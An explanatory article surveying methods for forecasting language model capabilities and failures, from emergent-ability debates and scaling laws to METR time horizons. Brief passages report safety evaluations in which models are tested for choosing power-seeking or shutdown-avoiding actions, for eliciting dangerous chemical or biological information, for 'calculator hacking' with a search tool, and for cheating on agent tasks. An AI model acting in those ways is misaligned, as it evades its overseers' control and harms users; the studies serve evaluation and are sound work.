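In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that the apparent jumps come mainly from the scoring. Exact-match scoring gives no credit for an answer with one wrong token. Multiple-choice scoring gives none until the model assigns the right option the highest probability. These two metrics accounted for more than 92% of the emergent abilities earlier researchers had listed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks.

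Schaeffer and colleagues also tested GPT-3 models on multiplication and addition. When they scored answers by exact match, which gives no credit for partly correct answers, accuracy on longer sums jumped sharply as the models grew. When they instead counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, performance improved steadily. With enough test questions, they found that even the smallest model scored above chance on exact match. They also produced jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any, by choosing a strict metric.

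The main evidence against this explanation comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models on the same data and found that models with the same loss had about the same skills, whatever their size. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start as loss fell. On the other four, which included MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems), scores stayed near chance until loss fell to about 2.2, then improved.

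On MMLU and a similar Chinese benchmark, the threshold remained when Du and colleagues measured the probability of the correct option instead of accuracy. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but they argue that this need not mean more skill. A model that puts all its probability on a random one of four options has an average Brier score, summed over the options, of 1.5. If it gives each option 25%, the score improves to 0.75, although the model is no better at identifying the correct answer.

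In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained models to add numbers, starting each from a different random point. The results fell into two clusters, even under a continuous measure of error. A developer who can afford only one large run could forecast the chance of each cluster but not which one the result will fall into.

A smooth metric may also measure something that nobody needs. If a metric counts correct tokens, a five-digit sum with one wrong digit gets most of the credit, even if that digit makes the answer wrong by thousands. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but others persist.

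Forecasting from small models depends mainly on whether they show any signal on a task. If exact-match scoring hides the signal, a finer metric or a longer test can recover it. But the 28 smaller models that Du and colleagues trained, on up to 500 billion tokens, all stayed near chance on the four hard benchmarks, so a curve fitted to their accuracy would have been flat. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a method for such cases. Researchers add hints to the questions so that small models get some of them right, fit accuracy to both compute and the amount of hinting, and use the curve for zero hints to predict how larger models will do unaided.

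### How many skills follow a smooth curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues to find out how often forecasts of skills can work. They tested whether a simple transformation of the loss would make its relation to performance a straight line. It did for 18 tasks, or 39%. On the other 28, performance fell as models improved, changed direction, showed no trend, jumped suddenly or was too noisy to extrapolate.

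The 39% figure applies to one set of models and tasks, not to benchmarks in general. Lourie and colleagues show how much the set-up matters by comparing the results with those of a second study by Magnusson and colleagues. Of ten tasks in both studies, three showed clearly different trends. On CommonsenseQA, performance changed direction in the first study but followed a clean curve in the second, which used more answer choices. On BoolQ, the second study showed no trend, but its models covered too narrow a range of losses to reveal one. Some irregular cases may therefore result from poor measurement, and better methods could make them predictable.

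The text used to measure loss can also change which training data looks better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a question-answering task. At equal loss, RedPajama looked better when they measured loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code.

Forecasts over shorter distances have done better. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits accuracy directly to compute, without predicting loss first. Its predictions for models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest fitted run were off by less than 3 percentage points on average. The fit used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. The method can therefore predict how fast a skill will improve once models show it, but not when the skill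 will first appear.

### Gains from reinforcement learning

The GPT-4 forecasts covered the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now spend heavily on a later stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens what leads to correct answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe its effect with an S-curve:

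R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of problems solved, R₀ is its starting value and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which R is halfway between R₀ and A, and B sets the steepness of the curve. This is the logistic curve with the logarithm of compute in place of time, except that the forecaster must also estimate the ceiling from the data.

For a model with 8 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) of a run and extended it to 100,000. For a larger model, they fitted it to the first 16,000 and extended it to 45,000. In both cases the later results closely followed the curve, and three repeated runs of one set-up gave ceilings within about 0.02 of each other. These forecasts extended a run already under way by a factor of two to three, which is far easier than predicting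 a new model with 10,000 times the compute.

Khatri and colleagues found that small tests could mislead. Training on larger batches of problems looked worse at first but reached a higher ceiling. With one training method, doing part of the calculation at higher numerical precision raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so a forecast made before that change would have been about nine points too low. The curves predict success on held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. In some runs with small batches, scores on these problems kept improving after scores on outside benchmarks had stopped rising.

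Other work suggests that performance in mathematics is relatively easy to forecast. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which gains rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. Both fitted the early data almost perfectly, and both predicted results in mathematics well up to twice the compute. Predictions for coding and planning varied more. The S-curve's ceiling is hard to estimate, since scores usually level off only at amounts of compute that most researchers can't afford.

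Extrapolation from one model size to another has a similarly short range. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) fitted a law to models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and applied it to one with 72 billion. Larger models learned more from each unit of compute, but this advantage leveled off as model size increased.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

A company may test a model on a few thousand requests and then release it to users who send billions. If a failure occurs once in ten million requests, the test will almost certainly miss it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the fact that a model can answer the same request differently each time. They define a request's elicitation probability, p, as the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behavior. A request with a p of one in 10,000 will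 probably look safe in a single trial, but its p still shows how close the model is to failing.

Their method has five steps.

1. Estimate p for each test request, either by sampling many responses or by calculating the probability of one particular harmful output from the model itself.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and estimate the share S of all requests that would score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 requests, S is about 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
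4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
5. To forecast the worst of n requests, set S = 1/n, which gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert the result back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution. In that case, the share of values above a high score falls exponentially as the score rises, so the logarithm of that share falls in a straight line. The theory allows two other patterns, but Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel partly by analogy with the power laws for training loss, since drawing more requests and keeping the worst resembles a search for failures.

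On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of requests divides −log p by the same factor, which is 1.5 in the invented example below.

| Number of requests | Elicitation probability of the worst request |
|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1 in 15 |

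A developer may also want to know the chance of at least one harmful response across all requests. That can be high even if no single request is very risky. If 100,000 requests each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 kinds of dangerous chemical or biological information. They made forecasts from small samples and checked them against the remaining requests. For comparison, they also made forecasts by fitting a normal distribution to all the scores, so those forecasts depended on ordinary requests as well as extreme ones. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

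| Quantity forecast | Test size | Target size | Extreme-value error | Rival's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | 100–1,000 | 10,000–90,000 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response | 1,000 | 10,000–500,000 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Since 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average absolute error was still below 0.02, because most of the probabilities were tiny. Larger tests helped, and with 900 requests and a target of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. The method's forecasts were too low in only 34% of cases, against 72% for the rival method, and in a safety test a forecast that is too low is usually the more dangerous mistake.

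The advantage was smaller in some other tests. Jones and colleagues gave a model different instructions about its role and asked it multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the rival method. The errors rose to 0.14 for their method and 0.18 for the rival when the small test had found no role that made the bad choice more likely than not, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

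In these experiments, the test requests came from the same source as the later ones. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real user prompts that an existing dataset had marked as toxic. It forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast used 250 prompts to predict the highest probability among 2,050 and was too low by a factor of about 60. So an eightfold extrapolation can fail badly, even though others by a factor of 100 have succeeded.

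Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors to the assumptions that the line stays straight beyond the test data and that the test contains the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to fail, a test of a million prompts will probably contain none, but ten billion prompts in use will contain about a hundred. The ten highest scores in the test then all come from other kinds of prompt, so no method of fitting a line to them can reveal the danger.

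They propose changing the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. During training, they repeatedly split the data into a small test and a large simulated deployment, and penalize the model for the forecast's error. This training cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and 60 in two artificial settings.

### Replaying old conversations

For failures common enough to count, a developer can reduce the mismatch by testing a new model on real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations between users and an earlier OpenAI model, removed the last response and had the new model write another. An automated grader counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehavior. The team analyzed about 1.3 million conversations in all, and it finalized its forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at that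 model's real failure rates.

When the rate of a misbehavior changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of cases, against 54% for a test built from prompts that had caused trouble before. That comparison covers only the kinds of misbehavior that both tests measured. The simulation had much less of an advantage over a forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better than that forecast on 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was no better. Among the 11 kinds whose rate changed by at least half, it did better on 8.

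The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web search tool as a calculator. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They then separated the effect of changes in what users asked from the effect of differences between the simulation and the live system, such as in how tools worked. These differences caused most of the large errors. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

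### A constant process and private data

Forecasts from small trials work only if the same process operates in the large ones. OpenAI built its training system to behave predictably as models grew. Even the link between loss and skill depends on this kind of control. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that the link holds across model sizes and designs, provided the training data stay the same. Forecasters who compare models from different developers cannot hold the data and methods constant, so they need other statistical methods. For rare failures, the process includes the users. People who want harmful answers change their requests when a model refuses, and people find new uses for a more capable model that no earlier test contained.

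Usually only the developer has the necessary data. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training compute and data, citing competition and safety, so nobody outside the company could have made or repeated its forecast. Real conversations are also private. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, a public set of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat of failure rates for recent OpenAI models were wrong by a factor of about three on average. Long tasks and tool use are rare in WildChat, and for the six kinds of failure most closely tied to them, the errors were about 37 times as large as for the rest.

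## Six statistical methods tested on 38 language models

Outsiders can make forecasts from the published scores of many developers' models, even though they cannot repeat a developer's private trials. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues compared six statistical methods for doing this in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025). In February 2025 they used one of the methods to forecast how well AI agents would perform at the start of 2026. An agent is a language model with software that lets it use tools and work through a task in many steps.

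### One step or two

A one-step method fits an S-curve directly to benchmark scores:

score = S(a + bx)

S is the logistic function, and the input x is either a model's release date or the logarithm of its training compute. A two-step method uses the same input to predict a general measure of ability, G, along a straight line. An S-curve then converts G into a benchmark score:

G = c + dx

score = S(a + bG)

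With two inputs and two general measures, Pimpale and colleagues had four two-step methods to compare with the two one-step methods.

Substituting the line into the S-curve gives S(a + bc + bdx), which is another S-curve in x. Two-step methods therefore assume the same course of progress as an S-curve fitted directly to x, but they can draw on more data. Few frontier models have scores on any particular agent benchmark, while many more have a general rating. A forecaster can estimate d, the pace of general progress, from all the rated frontier models, and b from every model with a benchmark score, even those far from the frontier. But the forecaster has to assume that the link between G and the score will stay the same. If developers start training models specifically for agent tasks, scores may rise faster than a forecast based on general ratings.

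### Two measures of general ability

One of the general measures comes from principal component analysis, which gives each benchmark a weight. The weights are chosen so that their squares add up to 1 and the weighted sum of scores varies as much as possible between models. That sum is the first principal component, or PC-1. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found that PC-1 accounted for nearly 80% of the variation among 77 models on eight benchmarks. If n benchmarks vary equally and every pair has correlation ρ, the share is (1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n, so 80% for eight benchmarks corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77, and PC-1 is then close to an average score.

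The other measure is the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. Elo ratings come from chess and work as follows:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A lead of 100 points means people prefer the higher-rated model 64% of the time. Elo has no maximum, so unlike a benchmark score it can keep rising. But it reflects the preferences of Chatbot Arena's visitors, which may have little to do with how well a model fixes software. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) also cites evidence that selective reporting of commercial models' results has distorted comparisons on Chatbot Arena.

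### Earlier work on predicting scores

According to *Sloth* (Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues, 2024), Owen fitted S-curves in 2024 to predict benchmark scores from training compute, using the same curve for every developer's models. This approach ignores differences between model families, which are sets of models that one developer trains in a similar way at different sizes. Some families get more ability from the same compute than others, for instance because of better data.

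Ruan and colleagues gave each family f its own line:

ability = ν_f + θ_f log C

C is training compute, and ν_f and θ_f describe how efficiently the family turns compute into ability. Ability is measured with three principal components. The S-curve from ability to a benchmark score is the same for all families. Within each family, compute explained more than 90% of the variation in the first component (PC-1).

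To test the S-curve, they fitted it to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama-2 7B, a small open-weight model, and predicted the results of 30 models trained with more compute. On tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, these predictions were much more accurate than predictions from compute alone. For two arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the compute limit to a quarter of its original value because too many of the smaller models already had near-perfect scores. They also predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks from those of weaker models. They registered their fitted curves in May 2024, and by September they had checked them against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and found the predictions accurate.

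But the method needs a model's scores on ordinary benchmarks to predict its score on a harder one, and next year's models don't have those scores yet.

*Sloth* predicts the results of larger models that a developer has not yet trained. It assumes that a few hidden skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, determine all the scores:

skill = α_f + β₁ log s + β₂ log t + β₃ (log s)(log t)

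Here s is the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. Only α_f differs between families, so one small model is enough to estimate it. On twelve benchmarks, Maia Polo and colleagues predicted the performance of each family's larger models from its smallest. The prediction errors were often lower than with Owen's method or a combination of principal components and compute. *Sloth* does not predict when a model will appear, and most of its predictions require at least one tested model from the family. Pimpale and colleagues added the release date as an input and forecast frontier performance instead of a typical model's.

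### The backtest and the choice of Elo

The 38 models in the backtest came from the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ran open-weight models on six benchmarks under the same conditions. The benchmarks cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, two kinds of reasoning and the ability to follow instructions. Pimpale and colleagues fitted each method to earlier models and compared its predictions with later results.

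They chose the method that predicts Elo from release date, then benchmark score from Elo. They describe its accuracy as competitive, and data availability also influenced the choice. Release dates and Elo ratings are public for most frontier models. Compute is usually unknown for frontier agents because most of them run on closed models. PC-1 requires results on the same benchmarks under comparable conditions, which are also hard to find. The backtest could include all six methods because developers of open-weight models usually disclose enough to estimate compute.

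A backtest of this size is weak evidence for ranking six methods, because errors on the six benchmarks are probably correlated. The leaderboard also contains no agent tasks, so the backtest could show that Elo helps predict how well models answer written questions, but not that the same kind of curve works for agents that write software over many steps.

### From a release date to a score

An example with invented numbers shows how the chosen method works. Suppose the best Elo rating was 1,300 at the start of 2025 and rises by 80 points a year, and that past results on some benchmark give this S-curve:

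Elo = 1,300 + 80 × (years since January 2025)

log(p / (1 − p)) = (Elo − 1,280) / 50

For a frontier model released in January 2026, the line gives an Elo rating of 1,380. The log-odds are then 100/50 = 2, which corresponds to a score of 88%.

If the best rating instead rises by 120 points, the log-odds are 2.8 and the score is 94%. The forecast is half a year behind, but its error is only 6 percentage points because the score is near 100%. On a benchmark where the forecast was 50%, the same change in log-odds would have raised the score to 69%.

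### The forecasts for January 2026 and the results

Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation, the effort put into getting good results from a model through better software, tools and prompts. For the low forecasts, they used agents with simple, unoptimized software, including 17 models they tested on SWE-bench Verified themselves. For the high forecasts, they used the best publicly reported scores, but RE-Bench had no high-elicitation results. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code for each task and 1 matches a human expert.

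| Benchmark | Low-effort forecast | High-effort forecast | Best result by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |

Measured against the results Epoch AI reported, the high-effort forecast was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified, 16 points too low on Cybench and 0.40 too low on RE-Bench, though the RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks. Assuming no change from the end of 2024 would have been worse on all three. Relative to that baseline, the forecasts have skill scores of 0.76 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.57 on Cybench (if its starting score was 45%) and only 0.23 on RE-Bench. AI Digest's human forecasters made similar errors on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench but were almost exactly right on RE-Bench.

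The low-effort forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench are harder to judge, because a fair test would run the models of late 2025 in the same simple software. Reasoning models also make low and high effort harder to tell apart, because they do extra computation even in simple software. The low-effort forecasts did not allow for this extra computation.

Pimpale and colleagues gave intervals for the dates when agents would reach certain scores, but not for the scores in January 2026. They calculated the intervals by drawing 10,000 random samples from their data, refitting the curves to each sample and recording when each fit reached the target score.

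| Target | Forecast date | 95% interval | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified, high effort | March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 | Between January and July 2026 |
| 90% on Cybench, high effort | December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 | 82% by the end of 2025 |
| 1.0 on RE-Bench, low effort | December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 | By the end of 2025 |

With low effort, the forecast dates for reaching 90% were June 2027 on Cybench and January 2028 on SWE-bench Verified. The date range for SWE-bench Verified in the last column is based on *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026), which reports a score of 97% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The high-effort forecast of March was therefore wrong by at most four months. The outcomes for SWE-bench Verified and RE-Bench fell inside their intervals, but the RE-Bench interval was almost eight years wide and would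 have been hard to miss. Resampling also measures only the uncertainty from having few data points, and it assumes that the line and the S-curve are the right shapes and that the trend will continue.

The two forecasts for each benchmark can also be used to express the errors in months. On Cybench, high-effort agents were forecast to rise from 66% in January 2026 to 90% in December, or about 0.14 in log-odds a month. At that pace they would have reached their actual score of 82% around July, so progress was about six months ahead of the forecast. Progress was about a year ahead on RE-Bench and about three months behind on SWE-bench Verified.

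### Where the errors came from

If E is the actual Elo rating of the best model and Ê is the forecast, the error on a benchmark is

log-odds of result − log-odds of forecast = b(E − Ê) + error of the S-curve

The last term includes any wrong assumption about elicitation. Since b is positive for every benchmark and E − Ê is the same for all of them, an error in the Elo trend shifts every forecast in the same direction. The high-effort forecast was too high for SWE-bench Verified and too low for Cybench, so an error in the Elo trend cannot explain both misses.

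A faster trend is still probably part of the explanation. Nearly all the data came from models that gained their abilities mainly by learning to predict text. Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too conservative because they did not account for reasoning models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that frontier progress on its index of many benchmarks became 90% faster in April 2024. Epoch AI also found that after the first reasoning models appeared that September, the frontier rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. The index is not Elo, so these figures don't show that Elo sped up as much.

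As a rough check, the table doubles the progress that the forecasts implied for 2025, in log-odds for the two percentage scores and in ordinary units for RE-Bench.

| Benchmark | Best at the end of 2024 | Forecast | Forecast with doubled progress | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 87% | 97% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 45% | 66% | 82% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 1.13 |

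Doubling the pace removes the error on Cybench, but the exact match is luck. The doubled forecast would be about 88% with the starting score of 35% that AI Digest used. Doubling the pace removes less than a third of the error on RE-Bench and makes the forecast for SWE-bench Verified much worse.

Later improvements in elicitation, the work of getting the best performance from a model, could explain the Cybench error equally well. The high-effort forecast was 33 points above the low-effort one on SWE-bench Verified but only 11 points above it on Cybench, probably because few people had yet tried to optimize agents for Cybench. If the gain from elicitation had been as large in log-odds as on SWE-bench Verified, the high-effort Cybench forecast would have been 87%. Better elicitation probably also contributed to the result on RE-Bench, because METR had made little effort to get the best performance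 from the models on which that forecast was based.

On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast error comes from the S-curve or the assumed gain from elicitation. Specialized software may help strong models less than weak ones, in which case a curve fitted to the best systems of 2024 would rise too steeply. The assumed ceiling of 100% may also be wrong, since some of the problems are flawed. Epoch AI doubted that flaws had kept scores near 80%, because it put the benchmark's error rate at 5% to 10% and the models it tested had together solved 87% of the problems. The later score of 97% is also evidence against a fixed ceiling in the 80s, unless leaked solutions helped models pass flawed problems.

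Early data would not have been enough to determine the shape of the curve. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) fits several curves to frontier scores through 2025 and estimates ceilings of 94% for MMLU and 92% for the science test GPQA Diamond. A straight line fits the MMLU scores almost as well as an S-curve, even though they have been near the top for years. For HumanEval, the best-fitting curve has an impossible ceiling of 104%.

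### Later tests of the methods

Later studies have tested parts of these methods but have not repeated the six-way comparison, so the ranking still depends on the original backtest. The largest test, by Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, concerned compute and used thousands of models and the same six leaderboard benchmarks. For each level of compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models stay below, fitted an S-curve to those scores and checked the curve against models from the next few months.

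On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, too many new models scored above the curve. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-curve's quantile loss was 21% lower than that of a constant prediction that did not depend on compute. These are short-range forecasts, because Zhang and colleagues tested the curve only at levels of compute that the earlier models had covered.

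They also estimated how the best scores for models with 13 billion parameters changed over time. On the mathematics problems, the estimate rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end, and on MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. A method that uses only a model's size would miss these gains. Compute is a somewhat better input than size, because developers now train small models on much more text, but it also omits improvements in training methods. Release date captures those improvements if they continue at a steady pace.

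The evidence on principal components is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that three components explained about 95% of the variation in scores but that only PC-1 clearly rose with compute, which supports its use as a general measure. Kearns argues that PC-1 mostly reflects model size. In Kearns's tests, a statistical model that separates size, ability and measurement error predicted results on unseen benchmarks more accurately. In *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025) object that Ruan and colleagues' approach predicts poorly because it needs a separate coefficient for each combination of model family and benchmark. Cai's team, which includes everyone who worked on *Sloth*, proposes a rival method. The objection applies less to Pimpale and colleagues, who fitted one curve per benchmark for all families.

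None of these studies tested Elo. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) suggests how much a single general rating can leave out. It predicts a new model's benchmark scores from older models' results and a few of the new model's own scores. For eight models released in 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, the median error was 6 to 12 percentage points with one known score, 3 to 8 with five and less than 4 with ten. An error of 6 points is as large as the error on SWE-bench Verified, even though these models already existed and nobody had to forecast their general ability.

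## METR's time-horizon trend

A rating such as Elo has no natural unit, so a forecast of 1,380 points means little until someone converts it into results on actual tasks. METR's time horizon instead expresses ability in human working time. When METR announced the measure in March 2025, it explained that AI agents seemed to struggle more with stringing many steps together than with single steps, so the length of a task should be a good guide to whether they can finish it. The graph of time horizons against release dates became one of the best-known charts in AI. According to Nguyen and Fithian, it helped prompt calls for slower development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and US Senator Bernie Sanders.

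### How METR measures a time horizon

Version 1.1 of METR's suite has 228 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks. Some take a person a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program checks whether each attempt succeeded.

METR first works out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to finish the task as fast as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people need one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is 2.5. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the tasks had no usable human times, so METR used an expert's estimate for those.

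Each model then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and METR's staff review suspicious successes for cheating. METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), which rearranges to log(p / (1 − p)) = β(log h − log t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human. METR estimates h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the chance of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. Setting p to 80% gives the 80% time horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

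In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure and found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. That corresponds to a slope β of about 0.86. At that slope, a model with a 50% horizon of one hour succeeds in 80% of attempts at 12-minute tasks and 20% of attempts at five-hour tasks.

A two-hour time horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, and models are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at that length is an average, and a model's chance of success varies widely between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian confirm that repeated attempts by one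 model at one task usually have the same result. If attempts were independent, about 60% of these sets of attempts would be all successes or all failures, but the actual figure is 83%. Eight attempts at one task therefore provide much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks.

Many jobs need far more than 50% reliability. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explained that some work is worth automating only if a model succeeds at least 98% of the time. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks at each length, more than the whole suite contains.

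### The line through frontier models

METR makes the famous graph in a second, separate step. It takes the models that had the longest horizon when they were released and fits a straight line to the logarithm of their horizons:

log₂ h = a + b × release date

The doubling time is 1/b. METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so its method does not build exponential growth into the results, and the points could have curved in either direction.

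In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues reported that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When they used only 2023 to 2025 and left out the very short tasks, the rate was within 11% of this. Because the record is long, an error in one model's horizon changes the estimate fairly little. For example, GPT-2's horizon may have been 0.5 seconds or 3 seconds. If the trend line were drawn through only GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025, this sixfold difference would change the doubling time from 5.7 months to 7.1. Including other models makes the effect smaller.

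Extending the seven-month doubling trend gave a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, by 2030. In its January note, METR stood by both the trend and that date, but it also reported that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months after the paper appeared. That growth implies a doubling every three and a half months. Doubling every seven months would have produced only a 2.4-fold increase.

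### Shorter doubling times

METR released *Time Horizon 1.1* on 29 January 2026. It estimated that the time horizon doubled every 196 days over the whole record (rounded to seven months), the same as its earlier estimate. But METR had not tested any pre-2023 models on the new tasks, so it used results from the old suite for the first three points of this trend. Since 2023, the estimated doubling time was 131 days, with a 95% interval of 107 to 161 days.

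Kinniment and colleagues published the next update on 20 November 2026, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, citing the news site The Information.

These figures come from different suites and different periods, so they do not by themselves prove that growth kept accelerating. The period affects the doubling time more than the suite does. In both the original suite and version 1.1, the doubling time is much shorter for recent models than for the whole record. Forecasters had to choose between the whole record, which covered more years, and the recent one, which had fewer models but probably described the current pace better.

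### The forecast for December 2026

In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. If d is the doubling time in months, the forecast for December 2026, 13 months later, is

horizon = 5 hours × 2^(13/d).

This gives a time horizon of about 18 hours if the horizon doubles every seven months, 48 hours if it doubles every four months, and 61 hours if it doubles every 3.6 months. METR published the 3.6-month figure only in November 2026, so nobody could have used it in a forecast made a year earlier. The next table uses the doubling times that METR reported for both suites in January 2026.

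| Models included | Original suite | Forecast | Version 1.1 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours | 196 days | 20 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours | 131 days | 41 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 62 hours | 89 days | 111 hours |

Two analysts could therefore both extend "the METR trend" for a little over a year and disagree by a factor of more than five.

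Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, faced this choice on 14 January 2026, two weeks before version 1.1 came out. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra set a higher median, 24 hours, because recent growth might have been faster. The 20th percentile was about 15 hours and the 80th about 40.

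Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and by early March METR had estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra did not take that number literally, because METR's suite had few long tasks and the human completion times for many of those were guesses. The individual results were more persuasive. Of 19 software tasks that should take people more than eight hours, Cotra counted 14 that Opus 4.6 had solved at least once and four that it solved reliably. Outside METR's suite, agents had built a web browser and a compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that it was no longer very plausible that agents would fail half the time at 24-hour tasks by December, and guessed that the horizon would by then be more than 100 hours.

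The latest published measurement lies between the two forecasts. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, which is at the top of Cotra's January range. If the horizon doubles every four months, the January median of 24 hours was about three months too slow, and the March forecast of 100 hours would be at least five months too fast. The year is not over, and METR may find longer horizons for models from late 2026, so the March forecast could still come true.

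A plain extrapolation from version 1.1's figures since 2023 gives 41 hours, which is more accurate than either of Cotra's forecasts. This one success is weak evidence for the method, because the same table of doubling times also yields 20 hours and 111 hours, and nothing in January showed which row to use. The November measurement also comes from a suite with different tasks, and earlier changes to the suite moved some models' horizons by half.

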